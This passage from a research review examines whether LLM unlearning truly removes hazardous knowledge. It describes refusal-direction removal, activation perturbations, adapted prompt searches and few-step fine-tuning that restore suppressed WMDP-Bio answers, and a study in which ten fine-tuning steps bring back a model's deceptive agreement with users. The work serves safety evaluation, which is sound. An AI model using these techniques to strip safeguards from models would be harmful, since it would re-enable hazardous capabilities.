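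Researchers choose whether to limit the length of the added vector, and how tightly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), who introduced the embedding-layer version in *Soft Prompt Threats*, set no limit because they wanted to find the worst behaviour the model could produce. A tight limit keeps the activations close to those the model would have computed without the vector, so the result depends more on the model and less on the vector.

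### Why one perturbation has to serve every question

If an evaluator fits a separate vector to each question, the vector itself can supply the answer. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that controlling one token's activations can dictate up to about 100 tokens of output.

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a test of unlearning that uses soft tokens, which are trained vectors that correspond to no word. They appended soft tokens to questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and counted how many it took to force out each answer. A Llama 2 model trained on information about these authors needed 2.95 tokens on average. Versions that had then unlearned the information needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the original Llama 2, which had never seen it, needed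 3.07. The differences were not statistically significant, so the test could not distinguish a model that knew the answers from one that could not have known them. A single soft token could even make a model produce a string of 150 random characters.

Using one perturbation for all 64 questions makes it harder for the perturbation to encode the answers, but does not prevent it. A string of 150 characters, each drawn at random from 94, contains about 983 bits, whereas the answers to 64 four-option questions contain only 128. Measuring accuracy on other questions solves this problem. The search never uses their answers, so the perturbation cannot contain them, and a higher score has to come from something already in the model.

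A perturbation that improves a model's answers to new biology questions does not necessarily recover knowledge of biology. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, cite evidence that language models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. A perturbation could in principle strengthen this shortcut, which would also work on new questions.

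Schwinn and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They trained the perturbation only to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer, so the model still had to supply the fact itself. With the perturbation, it gave significantly more correct answers than when they simply asked the questions.

### Removing the direction that unlearning added

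The other approach grew out of research on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that chat models' refusals depend on one direction in activation space. Removing that direction at every layer and every token made the models comply with many more of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, looked for a similar direction in unlearned models. They ran the same hazardous questions through the original model and the unlearned one, and averaged the activations at each layer. If $\bar h_0$ is the original model's average at some layer and $\bar h_w$ the unlearned model's, the direction, before and after scaling to length one, is

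$$r = \bar h_w - \bar h_0, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

To recover suppressed knowledge, they then deleted each activation's component along $\hat r$. PB&J uses the same projection to suppress knowledge.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were $(2, 1)$ in the original model and $(5, 5)$ in the unlearned one. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The unlearned average has a component of $5 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 7$ along this direction, and removing it gives

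$$(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The original average has a component of only 2 along the same direction, and removing it gives the same result, $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. This does not restore the original activations, because it also deletes whatever the original model represented along $\hat r$. In this example that is one of only two dimensions, but in a real model it is one of thousands. If unlearning mainly pushed the activations along that direction, the later layers get back nearly all the information they use.

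### What Łucki and colleagues recovered

Their experiments used Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before any unlearning. They compared three versions of it:

- The RMU version was the one that RMU's developers had released.
- They trained the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers as GradDiff does, but is less prone to runaway damage.
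- They trained the third with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary form of safety training, to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

The DPO version served as the comparison. If unlearning really removes knowledge, the first two should resist attacks that defeat the third.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
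| Direction removal | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adapted prompt search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Direction removal restored everything RMU had suppressed. The RMU model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original 64.4%, but the difference is about four questions out of 1,273, well within chance. Its score on the general exam MMLU barely changed, from 57.1% to 57.3%. The same operation recovered about 62% of what DPO had suppressed and 45% of what NPO had.

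RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, and removing the directions at those layers was enough for full recovery. Removing them at layer 7 alone still brought accuracy to 56.7%. The later layers work from layer 7's output, so most of the information must have survived in that output, alongside the meaningless signal RMU added.

An attacker can also estimate the direction without the original model. Łucki and colleagues did this by comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text or MMLU questions. Accuracy then reached 52.5% using Wikipedia text and 54.6% using MMLU questions.

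The **logit lens** reads answers from a model's middle layers by applying the model's final step to the activations at a given layer, as if no layers remained. Correct answers became readable at layer 19 in the original Zephyr, but accuracy in the RMU model was close to guessing at every layer. Direction removal recovered all of the knowledge from the same weights, so the logit lens alone would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone.

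**The adapted prompt search** changed only the input, but Łucki and colleagues needed access to the model's internals to find that input. The GCG jailbreak search had failed against Li and colleagues' RMU model, which had undergone unlearning. Łucki and colleagues put the optimised text before the question rather than after it, so that it could act before the model reached a hazardous term. They also rewarded text that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original model. Text optimised on six questions raised accuracy across the whole test. But the RMU model's written replies were often still wrong and overconfident, so the multiple-choice score overstates how useful the model had become.

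They also used RMU's direction to choose which words in a prompt to alter. Random changes to the spelling of the questions had made little difference. When they altered only the words whose activations pointed strongly along the direction, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions.

Fine-tuning needed very little text. The ten harmless examples came from the biology papers in Li and colleagues' retain set. Three passes over them, one example at a time, changed the weights only 30 times. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples fully restored the suppressed knowledge in all three models.

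Deleting weights also recovered some of the suppressed knowledge. The researchers removed between 0.9% and 2.4% of the model, choosing weights that mattered on hazardous texts but not on MMLU. Accuracy rose by more than ten points in each case.

Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures knowledge. The evidence is strongest for RMU, which was easier to reverse than DPO in every test except the logit lens. NPO held up best, and they saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also damaged the model's general abilities more than RMU did, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

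Later researchers built on the study, which appeared in September 2024. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, up from three, and used general-purpose attacks, whereas Łucki and colleagues had adapted theirs to each method. Che and colleagues included the two activation perturbations but not direction removal. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used direction removal, fine-tuning and the adapted prompt search as standard tests of models trained to avoid toxic language.

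### How activation tests compare with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is usually a stronger attack than changing activations. Che and colleagues found this, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found the embedding attack comparatively mild on models of seven to eight billion weights. Direction removal against RMU is an exception, since it worked slightly better than fine-tuning on five hazardous examples. Che and colleagues value activation perturbations for another reason, which is that the success of these attacks correlated with that of prompt attacks.

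The computation required depends on the implementation. Che and colleagues count 1 to 16 forward and backward passes for a fine-tuning attack, against 600 of each for a perturbation. GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward ones. These counts only roughly indicate the computation required, because text length varied between attacks. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked refusal training, their embedding attack needed less computation than fine-tuning and succeeded at least as often. But their fine-tuning run and task were different from those of Che and colleagues. Direction removal needs no gradients. The evaluator runs some example texts through the model, averages the activations, and from then on adds one subtraction per layer, which takes little computation.

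Activation attacks also require different access from fine-tuning. Removing a direction requires reading and overwriting activations while the model runs, and searching for a perturbation also requires gradients. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do all of this. A company may offer fine-tuning for a closed model without exposing its activations, so a customer could fine-tune the model, which is the stronger attack, but could not change its activations directly.

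If removing a direction from a model's activations restores its test score, the knowledge was still in the weights, because the removal adds no information. Fine-tuning on hazardous text is harder to interpret because it might teach the model facts it had lost.

### What a failed activation test shows

A failure to recover suppressed behavior is much harder to interpret. Sepahvand and colleagues applied RMU to two models and measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-2 Medium, direction removal raised toxicity from 0.363 to 0.525, about the level before RMU. On Gemma-2B, toxicity barely changed, from 0.356 to 0.357. Yet fine-tuning Gemma-2B on ten toxic examples raised its toxicity to 0.579, above the untreated model's 0.486. An evaluator who had tried only direction removal might have concluded that RMU had worked on Gemma-2B.

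Such failures may occur because suppression involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that parts of the refusal mechanism remain after one direction is removed. Something similar may have protected the NPO and DPO models of Łucki and colleagues. Removing a direction at any single layer brought them to 38% at most, well below the result of removal at every layer.

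The intervention can also break the model. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions at every layer of an NPO model that had unlearned cybersecurity, its score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 32.7% to 23.4%, and its MMLU score fell to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Removal at layer 15 alone left MMLU at 55.4% and raised the cybersecurity score to 35.0%, and fine-tuning on five examples brought it to 40.0%. A low score after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone unless the evaluator also checks that the model still works.

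A test can fail because it targets the wrong mechanism. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the ordinary refusal direction from chat models that had not gone through unlearning, and the models' answers to multiple-choice WMDP questions hardly changed, because that format rarely triggers a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model mostly refused in open-ended form had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 (1 would mean exactly aligned). In multiple-choice form, the similarity was below 0.04, close to that for harmless prompts. There was almost nothing to remove, so the unchanged score is not evidence about hidden knowledge.

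A failed test is informative if the evaluator has first shown that the same procedure works on a model known to have suppressed knowledge, such as Zephyr with RMU. The failure then suggests that the new model does not suppress knowledge by simply shifting the activations at the layers tested, but the knowledge may still be there. NPO resisted direction removal better than RMU did, yet fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples fully restored the knowledge that NPO had suppressed.

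## How few fine-tuning steps undo unlearning

Łucki and colleagues updated a model's weights 30 times on ten harmless examples, which restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Che and colleagues tried fine-tuning runs as short as one update against all eight unlearning methods.

### Nine ways to fine-tune an unlearned model

Their runs used three kinds of text:

- The forget set consists of biology papers that contain the hazardous knowledge. An attacker would have to know which papers to look for.
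- The harmless biology papers come from the retain set that Li and colleagues had assembled. Anyone with access to a university library could collect something similar.
- The Wikipedia articles have nothing to do with the removed subject. They come from the same source as the texts that Che and colleagues had used as their own retain set, so the models had already practised on this kind of text during unlearning.

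Some runs trained all of the model's weights, and others trained only LoRA matrices. In their appendix, Che and colleagues list these settings:

| Text | Weights trained | Examples | Examples per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | All | 400 | 16 | 25 |
| Forget set | All | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Forget set | LoRA | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| Forget set | LoRA | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless biology | All | 64 | 64 | 2 |
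| Harmless biology | All | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Harmless biology | LoRA | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| Harmless biology | LoRA | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| Wikipedia | LoRA | 400 | 8 | 50 |

Each fine-tuning example was an excerpt of at most 512 tokens, so 64 examples contained at most 32,768 tokens. The unlearning runs used 1,600 excerpts from the forget set, 25 times as many. The fine-tuning texts included no exam questions, so fine-tuning gained no advantage from exposure to the test format, whereas the prompt searches and activation perturbations used 64 sample questions from WMDP-Bio.

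### How much accuracy came back

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.70 on WMDP-Bio. If $A_u$ is a model's accuracy after unlearning and $A_t$ its accuracy after the strongest tampering attack, the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restored is

$$\frac{A_t - A_u}{0.70 - A_u}.$$

For representation rerouting (RR), this is $(0.66 - 0.26)/(0.70 - 0.26) = 0.40/0.44$, or 91%.

| Method | After unlearning | After the strongest tampering attack | Share of lost accuracy restored |
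|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | All |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.66 | 91% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | Over 0.62 | Over 78% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | Over 0.61 | Over 76% |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | Over 0.59 | Over 73% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 70% |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.35 or more | 22% or more |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 19% |

The entries marked "over" and "or more" are minimums derived from Che and colleagues' statements that fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that preserved general ability, and that GradDiff's model gained at least 10 points.

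ELM and RR had the two highest unlearning scores, but fine-tuning reversed nearly all of their unlearning, so the score did not identify which methods would withstand it. Latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for changes to its activations, did not help against fine-tuning either. The RMU+LAT model ended above 0.62, while the plain RMU model ended at 0.57.

Reporting the best of many attacks slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points, so luck can explain why ELM finished at 0.71, just above the original model, but not a gain of 30 points.

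The shortest fine-tuning run was a single update of all the weights, computed from 64 excerpts of harmless biology text. It raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. No method had lowered accuracy by more than 46 points, so one update restored over half of the lost accuracy in each of those six models. Because the excerpts were harmless, they probably didn't teach the models the missing facts.

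### Why TAR's resistance counts for little

TAR was the only method that resisted these attacks. Of the nine fine-tuning runs, one raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, according to Che and colleagues. (That does not quite fit their results table, where TAR's best gain under any tampering attack is 8 points, but the gain is small either way.)

Unlearning had left the TAR model barely able to write, so it was useless even before the attack. A developer could get the same protection by not releasing a model. Unlearning is useful only if the model keeps its other abilities, and fine-tuning reversed the unlearning in all six models that kept theirs.

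The damage probably doesn't fully explain TAR's resistance, though. GradDiff's model wrote almost as badly, and Che and colleagues do not count it as resistant. TAR's training against simulated attacks may well have helped, but the experiment cannot show whether it would still help in an undamaged model.

### Sixteen steps or fifty

Che and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods "within 16 steps". In the body of the paper, they write that every fine-tuning run used 128 examples or fewer, but their appendix lists 400 examples for four of the nine runs, one lasting 25 steps and three lasting 50. The 25-step figure also conflicts with that run's other listed settings, because two passes over 400 examples in batches of 16 would take 50 steps.

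The other five runs fit the claim, each using 64 examples and between 1 and 16 steps. Where a run went through its examples twice, the model saw 128 in total, which may be where the figure of 128 comes from. The paper's separate count of the computation used also gives 1 to 16 steps for fine-tuning. The list of settings may be out of date, or the description in the text may cover only some of the runs. The abstract published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* still has "within 16 steps".

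If the appendix is right, the results differ in how well they support the claim:

- The single-step result is unaffected. It comes from one run, and that run is among the short ones.
- The figures for the strongest attack may come from long runs. Each is the best result from several attacks, so the 91% for RR, for example, might have taken 50 steps.
- Everything about Wikipedia text comes from a long run, because the only such run had 400 examples and 50 steps.

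Stated cautiously, one step restored over half of the lost accuracy for six of the eight methods, and at most 50 steps restored about 70% or more in every usable model. The difference between 16 and 50 steps hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to release weights, since either is a very small amount of training. It matters more to someone comparing a new safeguard with these results, because a method that withstood 16 steps might look better than the earlier ones only because it was attacked for fewer steps.

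The parallel experiment on refusal does not have this problem. Its seven fine-tuning runs used 16 to 64 examples and took 2 to 16 steps. Che and colleagues made all the safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning was among their most effective attacks.

### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues also counted the forward and backward passes that each attack needed.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
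|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120 to 25,600 | 10 to 50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560 to 12,800 | 10 to 50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Activation perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 |

AutoPrompt, GCG, PAIR and BEAST are prompt searches. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to choose which tokens to swap. In PAIR, another language model writes text to add to the questions, and tries again after learning how accurate the answers were. BEAST builds up the added text without gradients, using the probabilities the model assigns to it. Pruning is a tampering attack that deletes the 15% of weights that appear to matter least. Che and colleagues also tried a handwritten prompt, which took some human effort but no computation.

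By this count, even a 16-step run takes hundreds of times fewer passes than GCG. The comparison makes fine-tuning look more efficient than it is, because one pass can process many texts. The single-step attack, for example, counts as one forward and one backward pass but processes 64 excerpts. The count also leaves out the runs of 25 and 50 steps.

A less generous count charges fine-tuning for every excerpt separately and treats each GCG pass as if it handled only one prompt. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes. The comparison then runs as follows:

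- The single step costs as much as $64 + 2 \times 64 = 192$ forward passes, which is about one twenty-seventh of GCG's minimum.
- A 16-step run with 8 excerpts per step costs $128 + 2 \times 128 = 384$, about one thirteenth.
- A 50-step run with 8 excerpts per step costs $400 + 2 \times 400 = 1{,}200$, a little under a quarter.

Fine-tuning still takes less compute than GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective prompt searches. Some fine-tuning runs also take less than BEAST, but the longest take more. These figures are still rough, because the excerpts were up to 512 tokens long and longer texts take more compute per pass.

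An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore recover the unlearned knowledge for less than a thorough prompt search would cost. An evaluator can add a few short fine-tuning runs to a set of prompt attacks with very little increase in computing costs.

### Whether later methods hold up better

Che and colleagues used a single model from 2024, and unlearning methods have changed since. Three studies from 2026 fine-tuned other models and confirmed that unlearning is easy to reverse, but none repeated the 16-step experiment exactly.

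#### A more precise way to unlearn

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduced a method called K-FADE, which tries to damage the forgotten subject while disturbing everything else as little as possible. GradDiff pursues the two aims with separate terms in its loss. K-FADE builds the second aim into the direction of each step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_F(w).$$

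Here $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set, which the method is designed to raise. The matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to changes in the weights. A small weight change $\delta$ shifts those predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} G\, \delta$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ shrinks the step in directions that would disturb predictions on the retain set.

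Suppose a model has two weights, and the retain set is 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second, so that $G$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$, an ordinary step along it disturbs the retain set by $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 1) = 50.5$. The corrected step is $(0.01, 1)$, which disturbs the retain set by $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 1) = 0.505$. This is a hundredth of the disturbance, and the corrected step still raises the forget loss about half as much as the ordinary one. A real model has too many weights to write $G$ out in full, so the researchers used an approximation.

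Eight K-FADE steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU and ELM gave similar results, at 30.4% and 29.8%. K-FADE changed the model's predictions on 30,000 everyday instructions the least, with an average KL divergence of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with RMU, ELM and K-FADE for 200 steps, with eight examples per step, on the same three kinds of text that Che and colleagues used. Nearly all of the WMDP-Bio accuracy returned. Wikipedia text alone brought the RMU and ELM models back to their original score. The K-FADE model resisted Wikipedia text best, but fine-tuning on either harmless biology papers or the forget set reversed its unlearning. The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, withstands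 fine-tuning.

The experiment shows that 200 steps were enough to restore the newer model's accuracy. The results are from the end of training, so accuracy may have returned much earlier. The learning rate was also lower than in any of the runs by Che and colleagues, so the 200 steps are not directly comparable with 16. The experiment is not a fully independent check, because Lev McKinney co-wrote both studies.

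McKinney and colleagues found a partial remedy for companies that keep their weights private and offer fine-tuning as a service. The company stores the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, then adds it again after a customer's fine-tuning. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy even in models that had been trained on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. It does not protect open-weight models, since an attacker would not add the difference back.

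#### One budget for eleven methods

Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same small fine-tuning attack on eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained LoRA matrices on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes in batches of four, or a little over 60 steps. They measured how much accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions rose.

The RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points and the Adaptive RMU model 30.2, which is practically all the accuracy they had lost, by an estimate based on the relative losses that Ataee and Triantafillou report. Gradient ascent, a close relative of GradDiff, removed 55.1% of the original accuracy and left the model at about the guessing level of 25%, so the original accuracy must have been near 56%. RMU removed 48.4% of that, or about 27 points, and Adaptive RMU removed 53.9%, or about 30.

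Six of the eleven models regained almost no accuracy, but none of them counts as a case of successful unlearning. Unlearning had barely changed three of them, so they had little to recover, and their accuracy changed by −0.2 to 0.6 points. The other three, including the gradient-ascent model, had collapsed. Unlearning had multiplied their perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text by roughly 100 to 1,000, and they regained at most 1.2 points. Judged only by recovered accuracy, these six would rank as the most tamper-resistant models in the study.

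A model can fail to recover because its general ability is too damaged, which is another reason to discount TAR's result. An evaluator can rule this out by checking general ability before the attack and confirming that unlearning lowered the score.

Ataee and Triantafillou used one setting with a deliberately low learning rate and did not try stronger attacks. We can use their figures to compare unlearning methods under equal conditions, but not to determine the most an attacker could recover after any of them.

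#### A behaviour instead of a body of knowledge

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to stop two models from agreeing with users' wrong answers without making the models forget the facts. The models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each had about 32 billion weights, four times as many as Llama-3-8B. Both could answer certain factual questions correctly, but when an instruction told them to keep the user happy, they often agreed with a user's wrong answer to the same question.

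One unlearning method trained a model for 500 steps to give the same honest answer with the instruction present as it gave without it. On questions kept out of training, an automatic check found that QwQ endorsed the user's false claim 71.1% of the time before unlearning and 1.1% after.

Ten fine-tuning steps were enough to reverse the unlearning. Each step used one example of the model deceiving a user. With ten examples from the unlearned data, the rate on other questions rose to 65.2%, and with ten examples from outside that data it rose to 78.8%, higher than before unlearning. In the same two tests, the DeepSeek model's rate rose from 4.9% to 82.5% and 80.6% respectively. Tang and Khanna also proposed PACT, an improved method that preserves more of the model's ability to follow legitimate instructions. When QwQ was unlearned with PACT, ten steps on the unlearned examples raised its rate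 from 2.9% to 59.3%.

Fine-tuning may have taught the models some of this behavior rather than restored it. After fine-tuning on ten such examples, the original models deceived on 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. Ten examples can also teach a model to agree with the user much more easily than they can teach it a body of biology.

The researchers had unlearned with LoRA, and a developer who releases such a model would normally merge the trained matrices into the main weights. When the researchers did this to QwQ and attacked the result with new LoRA matrices, the rate after ten steps was 2.2% in one run and 3.3% in another (6 and 9 of the 273 test questions). After 25 steps it was 88.3% (241 questions). Merging had delayed the reversal by a few steps, and a test that ended after ten would have made the model look robust.

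A version trained against simulated attacks followed a similar pattern on QwQ, with a score of about 4% after ten steps and about 85% after 25. Its resistance also depended on the attacker's learning rate. At three times the rate used in the simulation, ten steps raised the score to 72.9% on QwQ and 49.5% on the DeepSeek model. Both results suggest that evaluators should vary the number of steps and the learning rate and report how the score changes, instead of testing a single setting.

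Harmless training did not bring the habit back. After 100 steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions, the rates were 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for the DeepSeek model, close to where they had started. In the biology experiments, by contrast, harmless papers restored hazardous knowledge. But honest answers are a weaker test than harmless biology papers, because they are close to the opposite of what the attacker wants.

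Of these four studies, only Tang and Khanna's used fine-tuning to attack an unlearned model with many more than eight billion weights. None of the four measured whether hazardous knowledge returns as quickly in the largest current models.

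## Whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it anew

If an evaluator trains a model on biology papers and it then answers more biology questions correctly, the papers may have supplied the answers. The test would suggest that unlearning had failed even if it had removed all the targeted knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to fine-tuning tests in general. It applies most strongly to the runs in which Che and colleagues trained on the forget set, because that set contains the papers used to generate the WMDP-Bio questions.

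Their results give a partial answer. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 30% of the questions wrong, so it also had plenty to learn from the papers. Yet the strongest tampering attack raised its accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.71, while the RR model's rose from 0.26 to 0.66. The RR model's net gain equals 54% of the questions it had gotten wrong, compared with about 3% for the original. The questions the original model misses are probably the hardest, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but such a wide gap is hard to explain if the RR model was learning the answers from the papers.

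The single-step run gives another reason for doubt. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six methods, using 64 excerpts from harmless papers. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time anyway, so learning one answer adds only 0.75 to its expected number of correct answers. To gain 25 points on 1,273 questions, it would have to learn about

$$1{,}273 \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 424$$

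answers, or more than six from each excerpt of at most 512 tokens. One update is very unlikely to teach that much. Still, this is an argument from plausibility, and several groups have designed experiments that test the question directly.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the answer to a question had been different, for example that the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

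$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on one part of the set and test it on the rest. Learning that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model gets the second date right after training on the first, it must have kept the second date somewhere.

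They used four datasets:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU is the general exam, which they grouped into ten categories with little overlap.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They filtered out questions that resembled each other or tested a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

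The test group had 157 questions and the training groups had 628. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods (GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers). They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but retrained and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. For the main results, they kept only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

Retraining can also make a model better at the test format, so they retrained the original model in the same way and compared the two:

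$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For the three datasets of facts learned in the model's main training, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Guessing inflates this rate somewhat. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, giving it a recovery rate of $25/80$, or 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is $(70.4 - 25)/(80 - 25)$, or 83%, of the original model's points above guessing. Correcting for guessing does not change the conclusion that most of the information was still there.

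The researchers also tried RepNoise, which aims to make fine-tuning harder. After trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

#### Where the split can go wrong

The design depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the test group was 31.2%. With 157 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of several runs would score roughly this high by chance.

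Feng and colleagues ran a similar check on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, and the questions failed. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the fictitious authors were created, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it still scored significantly better on the others. The researchers attribute the improvement to patterns that the questions share. Some authors may also have appeared in both the training and test questions, since the set has ten questions per author.

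Random Birthdays, the dataset with the cleanest control, gave the weakest recovery. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after GradDiff and after training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded in the model and easier to remove for good. A small flaw in the data was enough to change the result. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset, which listed a few names twice with different birthdays.

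The researchers also built a model that certainly still contained the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays but was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

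That test shows that the method can find hidden knowledge, but it may still miss some. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, split the WMDP questions into groups A, B and C and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B in stages, first to A, then to A and B, then to all three. Fine-tuning on C's questions left accuracy on A at 26%, about the level of guessing, compared with 43% after ordinary RMU. Fine-tuning on the raw text behind C instead raised accuracy on A to 36%. An evaluator who used only the questions might have concluded that the model had lost its knowledge of A. But the raw text may also contain answers to some of A's questions, so part of the extra gain may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

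Low recovery is also ambiguous for newer methods. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested two of them on Llama-3.2-3B by fine-tuning on the same retain set that the unlearning had used, and reports that the models then showed 11% and 18% of the unwanted knowledge. Those figures could reflect real removal, or suppression that this attack did not undo.

### Related text that leaves out the answer

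Someone attacking a real model may not have a list of the facts it was made to unlearn. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on loosely related text could recover such facts. In one experiment, they made Phi-1.5 unlearn material about ten of TOFU's authors, then fine-tuned it on questions that never mentioned one chosen book by each author. In another, they made a Llama 2 model unlearn Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". After light unlearning, both attacks recovered the missing title or name more than 70% of the time, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

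The Phi-1.5 result is difficult to explain as new learning, because nobody could deduce an invented book title from the author's other books.

They explored the mechanism with lists of first names. They trained a Llama 2 model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony", so the text no longer showed which name came next. The table gives the share of tests in which the model produced the pair again.

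| Fine-tuning steps | 1 appearance of the pair | 3 appearances | 5 appearances | 7 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The column for a single appearance is a rough control. If the shortened lists had taught the model to write "Mark", the pair should have appeared in that column too, but it came back only where the original training had linked the two names strongly.

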